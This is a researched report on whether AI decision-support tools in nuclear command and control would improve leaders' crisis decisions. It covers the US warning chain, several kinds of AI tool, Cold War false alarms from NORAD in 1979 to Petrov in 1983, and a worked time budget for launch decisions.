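# AI decision support for leaders in a nuclear crisis: does it improve or worsen their decisions?

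## What could an AI tool tell a leader in a nuclear crisis?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The United States has built its system piecemeal since the 1950s, starting with a line of Arctic radars that it and Canada built to spot Soviet bombers. Many of the system's around 250 parts are old. The Pentagon is replacing much of it just as AI has become good at sorting images, merging data and drafting reports, so someone has to decide how much of that work AI should do in nuclear command.

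An AI decision-support tool is software that analyses information or suggests options for a human who makes the final decision. Few people in the American debate argue for giving AI a larger role. In January 2025 Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, debated the issue publicly in Washington. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, neither wanted AI to decide on a launch. Mineiro thought that faster analysis would give the president more time to think. Scharre expected AI to fail in a real nuclear crisis, because nobody has data from one to train it on, and he feared that people would by then trust it because it had worked well in peacetime. They could both be right about different tools, since a lot depends on which tool is used, at which step of the chain, and how far into the crisis.

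### From the sensor to the head of state

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command and control than other nuclear powers do, so this section uses it as the example. Suppose a missile is launched from somewhere in Asia. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes two layers of sensors. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat of the missile's engine within minutes of launch, and ground radars then follow the missile through the middle of its flight.

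*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides the next stage into four steps. In surveillance, the sensor network detects, identifies and reports an event. In correlation, analysts combine that report with others and with intelligence. In warning, staff watch automated displays and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. In assessment, a senior officer judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, that officer is the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The officer looks for evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the official name for this, "dual phenomenology".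 It is meant to prevent a fault peculiar to one kind of sensor from being enough to make an attack look real.

The assessment then goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. Harvey (2019) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that advisers use the conference to give the president what he needs to assess the attack and decide on a response. Harvey adds that Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, prepares strike options in advance and can adapt them quickly when events don't fit the plans. Advisers brief the president on whether an option is likely to achieve its aim, and on its legal and diplomatic consequences. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. If he does, the authenticated decision goes out as an emergency action message to missile silos,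 submarines and bombers.

A leader receives a crisis picture rather than sensor data. This picture is the merged account of events, forces and likely intentions that a staff or a tool presents, and most of the selecting has happened before the leader joins the call. An AI tool could be used at any of those earlier steps, and the leader would see only its effects. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that decision-makers may not even know that AI has shaped their understanding of a situation.

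Shanahan also describes the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine. In the table below, the middle column follows his definitions, and the last column lists uses of AI that officials and analysts have suggested.

| Function | What it covers | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Training scenarios; work on weapon safety and reliability |
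| Planning | Developing and changing plans for nuclear use | Target analysis; quicker revision of strike plans |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Sorting sensor tracks; merging sources; forecasting an adversary's moves |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Written assessments; comparison of options |
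| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable | Defending the links that carry orders against cyberattack |

The table's rows separate functions that Cortino and Murphy expect to overlap in a crisis, as people work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting reports. Advice to a leader comes mostly from the functions in the third and fourth rows. It also depends on planning, since the options available in a crisis are largely ones that planners wrote in calmer times.

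### Minutes after a launch, or days before one

Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way, which leaves minutes to respond. Strategic warning is notice that an attack may be coming, which leaves hours, days or weeks. In arguments about AI in nuclear decisions, one side often has tactical warning in mind while the other is thinking of strategic warning.

Tactical warning matters so much because of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. A state that keeps this option open has to detect the attack, confer and decide within a missile's flight time. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes of that time. That is too short to read a long assessment or ask how a forecast was made. A tool can help him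 only through work it finishes before those minutes begin, by removing false tracks from the screen or preparing options.

A crisis can also build over days. An adversary disperses its mobile missiles, cancels leave and moves its leaders, though it may only be holding an exercise. Leaders have time to question their analysts, telephone the other side and change their minds, so nearly every kind of tool could contribute something, including those too slow or too wordy for the first situation.

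Both tactical and strategic warning can fail through false alarms, where there is a warning but no attack, or misses, where there is an attack but no warning. A tactical false alarm might come from a faulty sensor whose readings look like missiles. A strategic false alarm might come from analysts mistaking an exercise for preparation for war. They may discover the mistake the next morning, but by then their own side could have raised its alert level, and the adversary would have to interpret that. A strategic miss is hard to notice as it happens because analysts see the mobilisation but explain it away.

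The two situations also affect each other. If a leader reads a forecast on Monday that an attack is likely, a sensor report of one on Thursday will seem more believable, even if the forecast was poor. If both rely on overlapping data or related software, the leader could easily mistake what is closer to one piece of evidence for two. The Pentagon's rule about independent sensors guards against this among radars and satellites, but it does not obviously cover an earlier forecast.

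Some of the disagreement between Mineiro and Shanahan shrinks once tools that classify launches are separated from chatbots that staff use for analysis. Mineiro argues for classifying launches quickly because an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive. Shanahan sees a more immediate and underestimated risk in chatbots like ChatGPT, which staff may use in ordinary analysis long before anyone reports a launch. A reader could accept her argument and still share his fear about the intelligence reports.

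### Five kinds of tool

"AI" covers techniques from different generations, which fail in different ways. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, separates rule-based software from deep learning. Rule-based software follows rules that programmers write by hand. It is dependable when inputs are predictable but unreliable in situations the rules don't cover. Nuclear command systems have contained it since the Cold War, for tasks such as missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders. Deep learning extracts patterns from large amounts of data through many layers of artificial neurons. It handles far messier inputs, but people find it hard to trace how a model got from input to output, and the model can be confidently wrong.

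The simplest of these tools is the launch classifier, which labels a track (a moving object or flash that a satellite has registered) as probably a missile or probably not. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force news release (Sodders, 2023), reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators see these tracks on their screens, but hardly any get near a president. The release describes False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software that filters out false tracks by weighing dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent and discarded no real event.

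That is a good result, but an 80 per cent cut still leaves about 240 false tracks per real one, down from 1,200, so a track that survives the filter is almost certainly false. The claim that the software lost no real events is hard to assess because Sodders doesn't say how many the study contained. If they were as rare as in daily operations, the study had about eighty, and missing none of eighty is consistent with a true miss rate of three or four per cent.

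It also matters whether operators still see a track that the software marks as false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. An attentive operator could then catch a mislabelled missile, which would be impossible if the track never appeared. Stengel also granted that developers have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they emerge, which suggests that the classifier will typically miss missiles unlike those it was trained on.

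Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, mentions two tools closely related to classifiers. One would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and the other would monitor the sensors themselves for readings that suggest a malfunction. The second idea seems especially promising, since technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms. Agahi also cautions that judging whether a detected launch is a threat takes political and military context that any such software may lack.

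Some of that context could come from tools that merge sources. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, was looking for one. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) asks vendors for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. New data must appear on the display within five seconds, preferably two. Alerts must carry confidence scores and a record of the sources behind them, and the Unit also wants predictions of "threat behaviors". The alerts could go to an analyst who checks each one, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows.

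Such a tool typically errs by making the evidence look clearer than it is. When it merges two reports that come from the same original, they can look like independent confirmation. When a radar and a satellite disagree, it may combine their data into a single track with a middling confidence score, hiding the disagreement that would have been the most useful thing for an officer to know. These errors explain the demand for a record of sources, which would let a human examine each source separately if there were time. The scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Unless about nine in ten of the alerts marked "90 per cent" turn out to be right, the number misleads whoever reads it.

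An AI tool that forecasts intent uses data such as troop movements, imagery of bases, public statements and trade figures to estimate the probability that an adversary will take a particular action. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a commercial example from Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret because, if most of the questions were about events that rarely happen, someone who always answered "no change" might have scored as well. A nuclear attack is the extreme case of such an event. The characteristic error in these forecasts is to mistake a pattern in the data for a sign of intent, and a leader may have no quick way to find out which pattern produced the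 forecast.

Option generators take a goal, a list of targets and the state of a country's own forces, and propose courses of action, perhaps ranked. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the National Security Council, describes a possible example in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. During a nuclear war, software might track which targets other weapons had already destroyed and which no longer served the president's political objective, which would overwhelm a human staff working minute by minute.

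American planners already put numbers on strikes, and the numbers show how such a tool could mislead. The Department of Defense defines damage expectancy (DE) as a product:

DE = WSR × PLS × PTP × PD

WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike before launch, PTP the chance that it gets through the defences, and PD the chance that it does the intended damage on arrival. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the option scores about 0.58. If the president waits, incoming warheads may hit the silos first. Lowering PLS to 0.4 to reflect that risk cuts the option's score to 0.29. A tool that ranked options by damage expectancy would therefore tend to rank early launch higher, even if nobody had programmed it to favour speed. The formula has no term for the possibility that the warning is false. Waiting, or telephoning the other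 capital, would get no score unless somebody had put it on the list of options.

Language models are the most flexible of the five and probably the easiest to start using without anyone noticing. They are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. Given intelligence reports, a language model could draft an assessment, summarise a disagreement between agencies or write scenarios of what an adversary might do next. Its best-known error is the hallucination, a fluent but unfounded statement. Saltini thinks hallucinations might help in training and war games, where an odd scenario challenges the players. In a morning briefing, though, a hallucination is hard to spot because it reads just like the true sentences around it. A summary can also reduce three agencies' differing views, held with different degrees of confidence, to a single view.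 Shanahan regards current models as too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He wants officials to disclose any use of them in assessments that support nuclear options, because text from a model can pass from one report to the next until nobody remembers its source.

### What states have and what they are considering

American early warning is already partly automated. Agahi describes current systems in which the technology detects and tracks possible launches and human operators interpret them. The Space Force continues to add automation. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* reports new ground software for missile warning that works with the infrared sensors faster and more automatically. The Space Force doesn't call that software AI, and there is no particular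 reason to think it is.

The false-track classifier was one stage further from operational use when its makers last gave a timetable. Sodders expected operational acceptance by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, likewise wrote that operators would start using it at the SBIRS ground stations in 2025. It is unclear whether that happened. In November 2026, Agahi still discussed what the software could do "if successful".

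The Defense Innovation Unit's merging tool is at an even earlier stage. The Unit was collecting proposals until 24 September 2026, so the tool exists only as a specification. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project as part of missile defence, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The Unit's call for proposals does not mention nuclear command. But software that keeps an up-to-date account of missile threats would clearly interest the people who warn of missile attack, and Agahi discusses the tool in that context.

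As far as the public record shows, option generators and language models that would advise a president directly are still proposals. Cortino and Murphy note that the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy listed "advanced decision support technology" among possible improvements to NC3, but the review did not link the phrase to AI.

In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is putting its effort into intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. It has used AI for analysis and planning in the fighting with Iran. This fits Shanahan's expectation that AI will reach nuclear decisions indirectly, through conventional systems whose output becomes part of the information leaders receive in a crisis.

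Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Earlier that year, Breaking Defense had described nuclear command as off-limits to AI. These statements are hard to reconcile with the machine-learning classifier due for the SBIRS satellites, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an element of NC3. Perhaps Shanahan meant the formal decision procedures, or doesn't count a track filter as AI in the relevant sense. The boundary of NC3 may also be vague, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems by Shanahan's count, and many others feed into them. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, is much more permissive in the ChinaTalk conversation. He thinks AI has to run throughout NC3, especially in early warning, and that the line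 should be drawn at the decision to use the weapons.

Less is public about other countries. Saltini covers the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and believes that all five are considering AI for functions that touch nuclear decisions. She sees a rough consensus on using AI to collect intelligence, identify objects and merge sensor data into a live picture. She infers much of this from the states' nuclear postures and their need to modernise, and says that some speculation is unavoidable.

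In November 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement does not show what software Chinese analysts use. Russia has made no similar statement, though Saltini reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement will stay central. Russia also has Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Perimeter automates part of the process that leads to a launch order, so it is poor evidence about whether Russian officers use AI to interpret warnings. Saltini's survey does not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, and none of them is open about how its command system works.

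Secrecy hides the details most needed to judge these tools. Outsiders don't know the error rates of a classifier in service, what an operator sees when the software and a radar disagree, or whether a language model drafted any part of an assessment that reached a head of state. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military "a well-kept secret", and governments face much the same secrecy from one another. A state that suspects its rival of handing more to machines than it admits may act on that suspicion. Shanahan thinks the perception alone could be destabilising.

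### What would make a decision better

Nobody can judge these tools by how nuclear wars turned out, so "better" needs a definition beforehand. One definition is that the tool leaves the leader with fewer false beliefs, making him less likely to think an attack is under way when it isn't and less likely to miss a real one. His confidence matters too, because a president who is unsure for good reason is better placed than one who is certain and right only by luck.

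Improving a leader's decisions can also mean giving him more usable options. Variations on one strike don't count as more options. An option is usable if the leader understands it, his forces can carry it out in the time left, and it serves one of his aims. Waiting for more information should be among the options. A tool could improve a leader's beliefs about the crisis but do badly at giving him usable options. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus Power, concedes in a passage quoted by The New Republic that AI can make the situation clearer while making the choices more complex.

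The benefit that advocates mention most is more time for the leader, which is easy to confuse with speed. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". If software detects and sorts information faster, the leader gains time only if he keeps the minutes saved and isn't expected to answer sooner.

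The last criterion is the absence of unwanted escalation. Escalation is unwanted when an error, or one side's misreading of the other's precautions, takes a conflict further than the leaders on either side intended. Deliberate escalation doesn't count as a failure in itself, because a leader may be right to raise the stakes.

These four can conflict even when a tool works perfectly. Shanahan thinks it would be especially destabilising if AI could reliably find an adversary's mobile launchers and submerged submarines. A leader with such a tool would have fewer false beliefs and a new option. But his adversary would have a reason to strike first, because he could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

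## What happened when earlier machines warned of nuclear attack?

No AI tool is known to have advised a leader during a nuclear alarm, so the nearest evidence is what happened when older machines raised one. The fullest records are American and date from 1979 and 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, lists 3,703 conferences in eighteen months at which duty officers dealt with events that posed no threat, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only four times in that period. The next step, a missile attack conference with the president, had never happened.

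Two of the four alarms began with real objects in the sky. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and falsely reported a missile launch. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes this alarm. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, heard that a submarine had fired a missile off the Oregon coast, and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 Soviet crews fired missiles in training, and the computed area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the president's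 emergency command plane had begun to roll.

The other two alarms came from faults inside the warning system itself.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that displays at three other command centres showed the same attack, which had the pattern of an all-out strike on command posts, bombers and missile silos.

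The false warning at NORAD looked real because it came from a simulation designed to look like an attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), however, the simulation software was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the failure.

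Harold Brown, the defense secretary, sent Carter the official account, which survives in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at NORAD could not tell at once from the display that the attack was false, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's processed version. They noticed the mismatch within a minute. A duty director at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's command plane took off, but the president was not aboard.

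That timeline is uncertain. According to records the National Security Archive published later, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown was responsible for the warning system and was reassuring the president about it, so his figure of six minutes is not a precise measure of how fast people catch such an error.

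The computer fault in Colorado also caused a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, though it may also have been sincere.

### The 46-cent chip

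At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes, its screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

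Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different centres were seeing different attacks. Yet the alarm lasted more than half an hour. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. The Pentagon's duty officer, who already believed there was no attack, called a threat assessment conference to close the matter. But calling the conference triggered other procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

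A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a test message to check that its lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

On 6 June NORAD reproduced the error while running the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and a program meant to block false data failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and crews started their engines again, three days after the fault had become known. SAC's duty officer was following instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. SAC later told him to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first, but only "under most conditions". According to Brzezinski's *Missile Warning Incident*, the Pentagon's other quick remedy was a permanently open secure telephone line between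 the centres, so that people could override a false computer warning sooner.

The best-known story about these alarms also involves Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came in the middle of the night and the 2,020 and 200 missiles on the screens add up to roughly the number Odom reported. If so, Brzezinski heard the missile count before he heard the doubts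 about it, even though officers in the command posts had stopped believing the screens within minutes.

### Petrov's five missiles and Norway's rocket

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to judge whether the launches were real. By his account, the computer rated the reliability of the warning as "highest".

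According to Physics Today, Petrov disbelieved the warning mainly because he expected the Americans to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because the radars could detect a missile only well after its launch, as the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) explains. In the first minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. His reasoning about the number of missiles was stronger, but it relied on a guess about American strategy and would have been wrong if the Americans had opened with a small strike on the Soviet leadership.

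It is unclear how far up the chain of command this alarm went. Petrov told his commander that the system was giving false information, according to an Associated Press interview with him published in the Los Angeles Times. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he breached his instructions by not reporting the launches to his superiors at all. Both accounts may describe the same call, since he could have reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his commanders would have done if he had reported an attack. Researchers have since based experiments on his dilemma.

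On 25 January 1995, a false alarm reached Russian President Boris Yeltsin. Russian radar operators had seen a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast on a path that at first resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some analysts suspect he exaggerated the episode.

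No machine malfunctioned in this case. The radar correctly detected a large rocket, but the operators also needed Norway's notice of the launch, which was elsewhere in the Russian bureaucracy and had not reached them.

### RYAN and the fear of a first strike

In all these false alarms, people had to find out whether missiles were attacking their country. The KGB's RYAN programme (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") was meant to detect intent, by identifying Western preparations for a first strike before any launch. It combined a computer model with a large effort by people collecting intelligence.

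The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report that stayed secret until 2015. The model drew on as many as 40,000 weighted items about the military, economic and political strength of the two countries. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against that. A score of 60 counted as safe, 70 was better, and a score below 40 meant the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior. The board reported that by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

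The index measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, but the KGB used it as a warning of attack. That use assumed the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead, and none of the 40,000 items tested that assumption. Because American power was fixed at 100, a bad year for the Soviet economy would lower the score and seem to bring war closer, even if American leaders had done nothing. More data could make the score a more precise measure of power without making it a better sign of American intentions.

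Moscow told the KGB officers who collected warning signs to look for such things as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later published some of these instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. He recalled that his colleagues mostly did not believe an attack was coming but sent in alarming observations anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as grounds for more concern and asked for more. By his account, during a NATO exercise in November 1983, Moscow even told its stations that American bases had been put on alert when they had not.

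That exercise was Able Archer 83. In the scenario published by the National Security Archive (2016), NATO commanders asked political leaders for permission to use a few nuclear weapons, received it, and moved on to a wider strike when the first one failed. The Soviet Union flew extra intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. American intelligence analysts noted these steps in a 1984 estimate but concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 board thought this conclusion far too confident and believed the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

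Historians still disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. Nate Jones, who wrote a book about it from declassified records, thinks the fear in Moscow was real and the danger serious. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew it was watching an exercise, and that in 1983 RYAN was still closer to a plan than a working system. The board had only American intelligence to go on, so Miles's evidence from Eastern bloc archives deserves considerable weight, but it doesn't settle what a few ageing men in the Politburo privately feared. RYAN probably did not bring war close by itself, though its design would have made already frightened leaders more afraid.

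An error of this kind is also much harder to catch than a false missile track, which is exposed within half an hour or so when no warheads arrive. A month without an attack could not show that RYAN was wrong, because the Americans might merely not have been ready yet. The people in the chain did not correct the machine either. Those in London sent Moscow their observations without mentioning their doubts.

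### Did human judgement save the day?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the electronics produced false information, people evaluated it correctly, and the country was never close to nuclear war. That has become the usual lesson. But the GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be right, because running bombers' engines is far short of a nuclear launch but is still a reaction to an attack that did not exist.

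People also caused much of the trouble. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and an attempt to make inadequate computers do the job. Staff tested an attack scenario on a system connected to live displays, and engineers chose a test message that differed from an attack warning by one digit. In Moscow, someone failed to pass on Norway's letter about a planned rocket launch.

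The American officers were right to compare the alarm with a second source. They could do so because, as Brown pointed out to Carter, their boards showed raw sensor indications alongside NORAD's processed numbers. An equally sensible officer who saw only the processed numbers might have had little reason to doubt the November 1979 alarm. For designers of software that merges sensor data, the officers' reliance on raw data seems a more useful finding than the general one that people have good judgement, because a merged display that hides its sources would make the same comparison impossible.

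Better software, not necessarily AI, might have ended some alarms sooner. After June 1980 NORAD added a standard error check to its messages, which would probably have caught the stray twos. A program that matched radar tracks against launch notices could have identified the Norwegian rocket. In 1983, a classifier trained on examples of sunlit clouds might have rejected the five reported launches, but the satellites were new and their designers had not solved this problem. Without such examples, a classifier could as easily have confirmed the error with a high score. Better classification would not have improved RYAN as long as the KGB assumed that weakness invites attack.

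A more basic problem with using these cases as evidence for human judgement is that every alarm was false. An officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have had a perfect record, so they don't show whether people would recognise a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether controllers who had dealt so well with stray data could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

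The known false alarms all ended without nuclear war, but one that led to war might have left nobody to investigate it. Four good outcomes are weak evidence of how reliable the safeguards were. If people caught such errors only 80 per cent of the time, they would still catch four in a row about two times in five. The count of alarms is also incomplete. NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers before June 1980 and could only guess that false data appeared two or three times a year. Nuclear powers other than the United States have published far less.

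Most of these alarms also came at fairly calm moments. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited in the National Security Archive's 2012 account, argued that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A false alarm during a Soviet test was plausible, given what happened in March 1980. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that some routine Soviet tests already led SAC to alert its crews. If one had taken place during the chip failure, the sensors would have shown real missiles while the screens showed thousands, and comparing the two would have exposed the error much less clearly.

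The damage a false alarm can do depends partly on what a state plans to do before it is sure an attack is real. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected to giving the American war plan a new option, launching missiles while under attack, because warning systems were "just not good enough". Pranay Vaddi, the former arms control official, says in the ChinaTalk conversation that a stronger safety culture has made it much harder, though not impossible, for false alarms like those of the Cold War to happen. He is probably right about repeats of the old faults, but those faults all differed from one another (the test scenario, the chip, the clouds and the unread notice). After the second, Brown warned Carter to expect another, "unrelated malfunction".

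## Does AI give leaders more time or less?

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 needed a few minutes to check the warnings on their screens against data from the sensors. Advocates of AI in nuclear command expect it to leave more time for such checks, and critics expect it to leave less.

### A budget for thirty minutes

A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department. Crews need 5 to 15 of those minutes to carry out an order after receiving it. Some missiles fired from submarines could arrive much sooner, though the study doesn't say how much.

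The table below is a time budget, in minutes, for a president who wants to launch before the first warhead lands. The 30-minute flight time comes from the CNA study, as do the times for carrying out an order: 10 minutes is the middle of the study's range and 5 is the fastest. The six minutes for assessment is close to the figure Harold Brown gave Carter for November 1979. The other figures are assumptions, including the 15-minute flight time for a submarine-launched missile. The "with AI" columns assume that software halves the assessment time and changes nothing else.

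| Step | Land-based missile | Land-based, with AI | Submarine missile | Submarine, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Conference and briefing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrying out the order | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 8 | 11 | −2 | 1 |

With AI, the president's time to decide against a land-based missile grows from 8 minutes to 11. This gain is useful but small compared with the uncertainty about how long crews need. If they need 15 minutes, he has 3 minutes without AI and 6 with it. If they need only 5, he has 13 without AI and 16 with it. So anyone who wanted to give a president more time would have to examine how the order reaches the crews at least as closely as the assessment.

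In the submarine columns, the president's missiles would leave two minutes too late without AI even if he decided instantly, so his advisers would have to plan on absorbing the strike. With AI, they can offer him a launch if he decides within sixty seconds. He technically has more time, but he also has a terrible option that he didn't have before. It is hard to call that an improvement unless his forces could not survive the strike.

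### The case for more time

McDonnell and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might give leaders more time to decide, a benefit they call "decision time expansion". AI could reveal an adversary's preparations or launches earlier, help staff assess an attack and compare responses, and speed up the checking and sending of orders. It could also make launchers and communications harder to destroy, so that a leader would feel less pressure to use weapons before losing them. These are informed proposals, drawn from existing literature and two day-long workshops with experts, and nobody has measured how much time they would save.

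Earlier detection could save leaders the most time, because it could save hours before a launch. After an American spy plane photographed Soviet forces in Cuba in 1962, at least 36 hours passed before senior officials heard what the pictures showed. Analysts had to receive, process and interpret the film, partly with a room-sized computer that estimated the lengths of missiles. Modern software could do some of that work in minutes. With an extra day, a leader can send an envoy or ask for a second opinion. Three extra minutes after a launch would not be enough for either.

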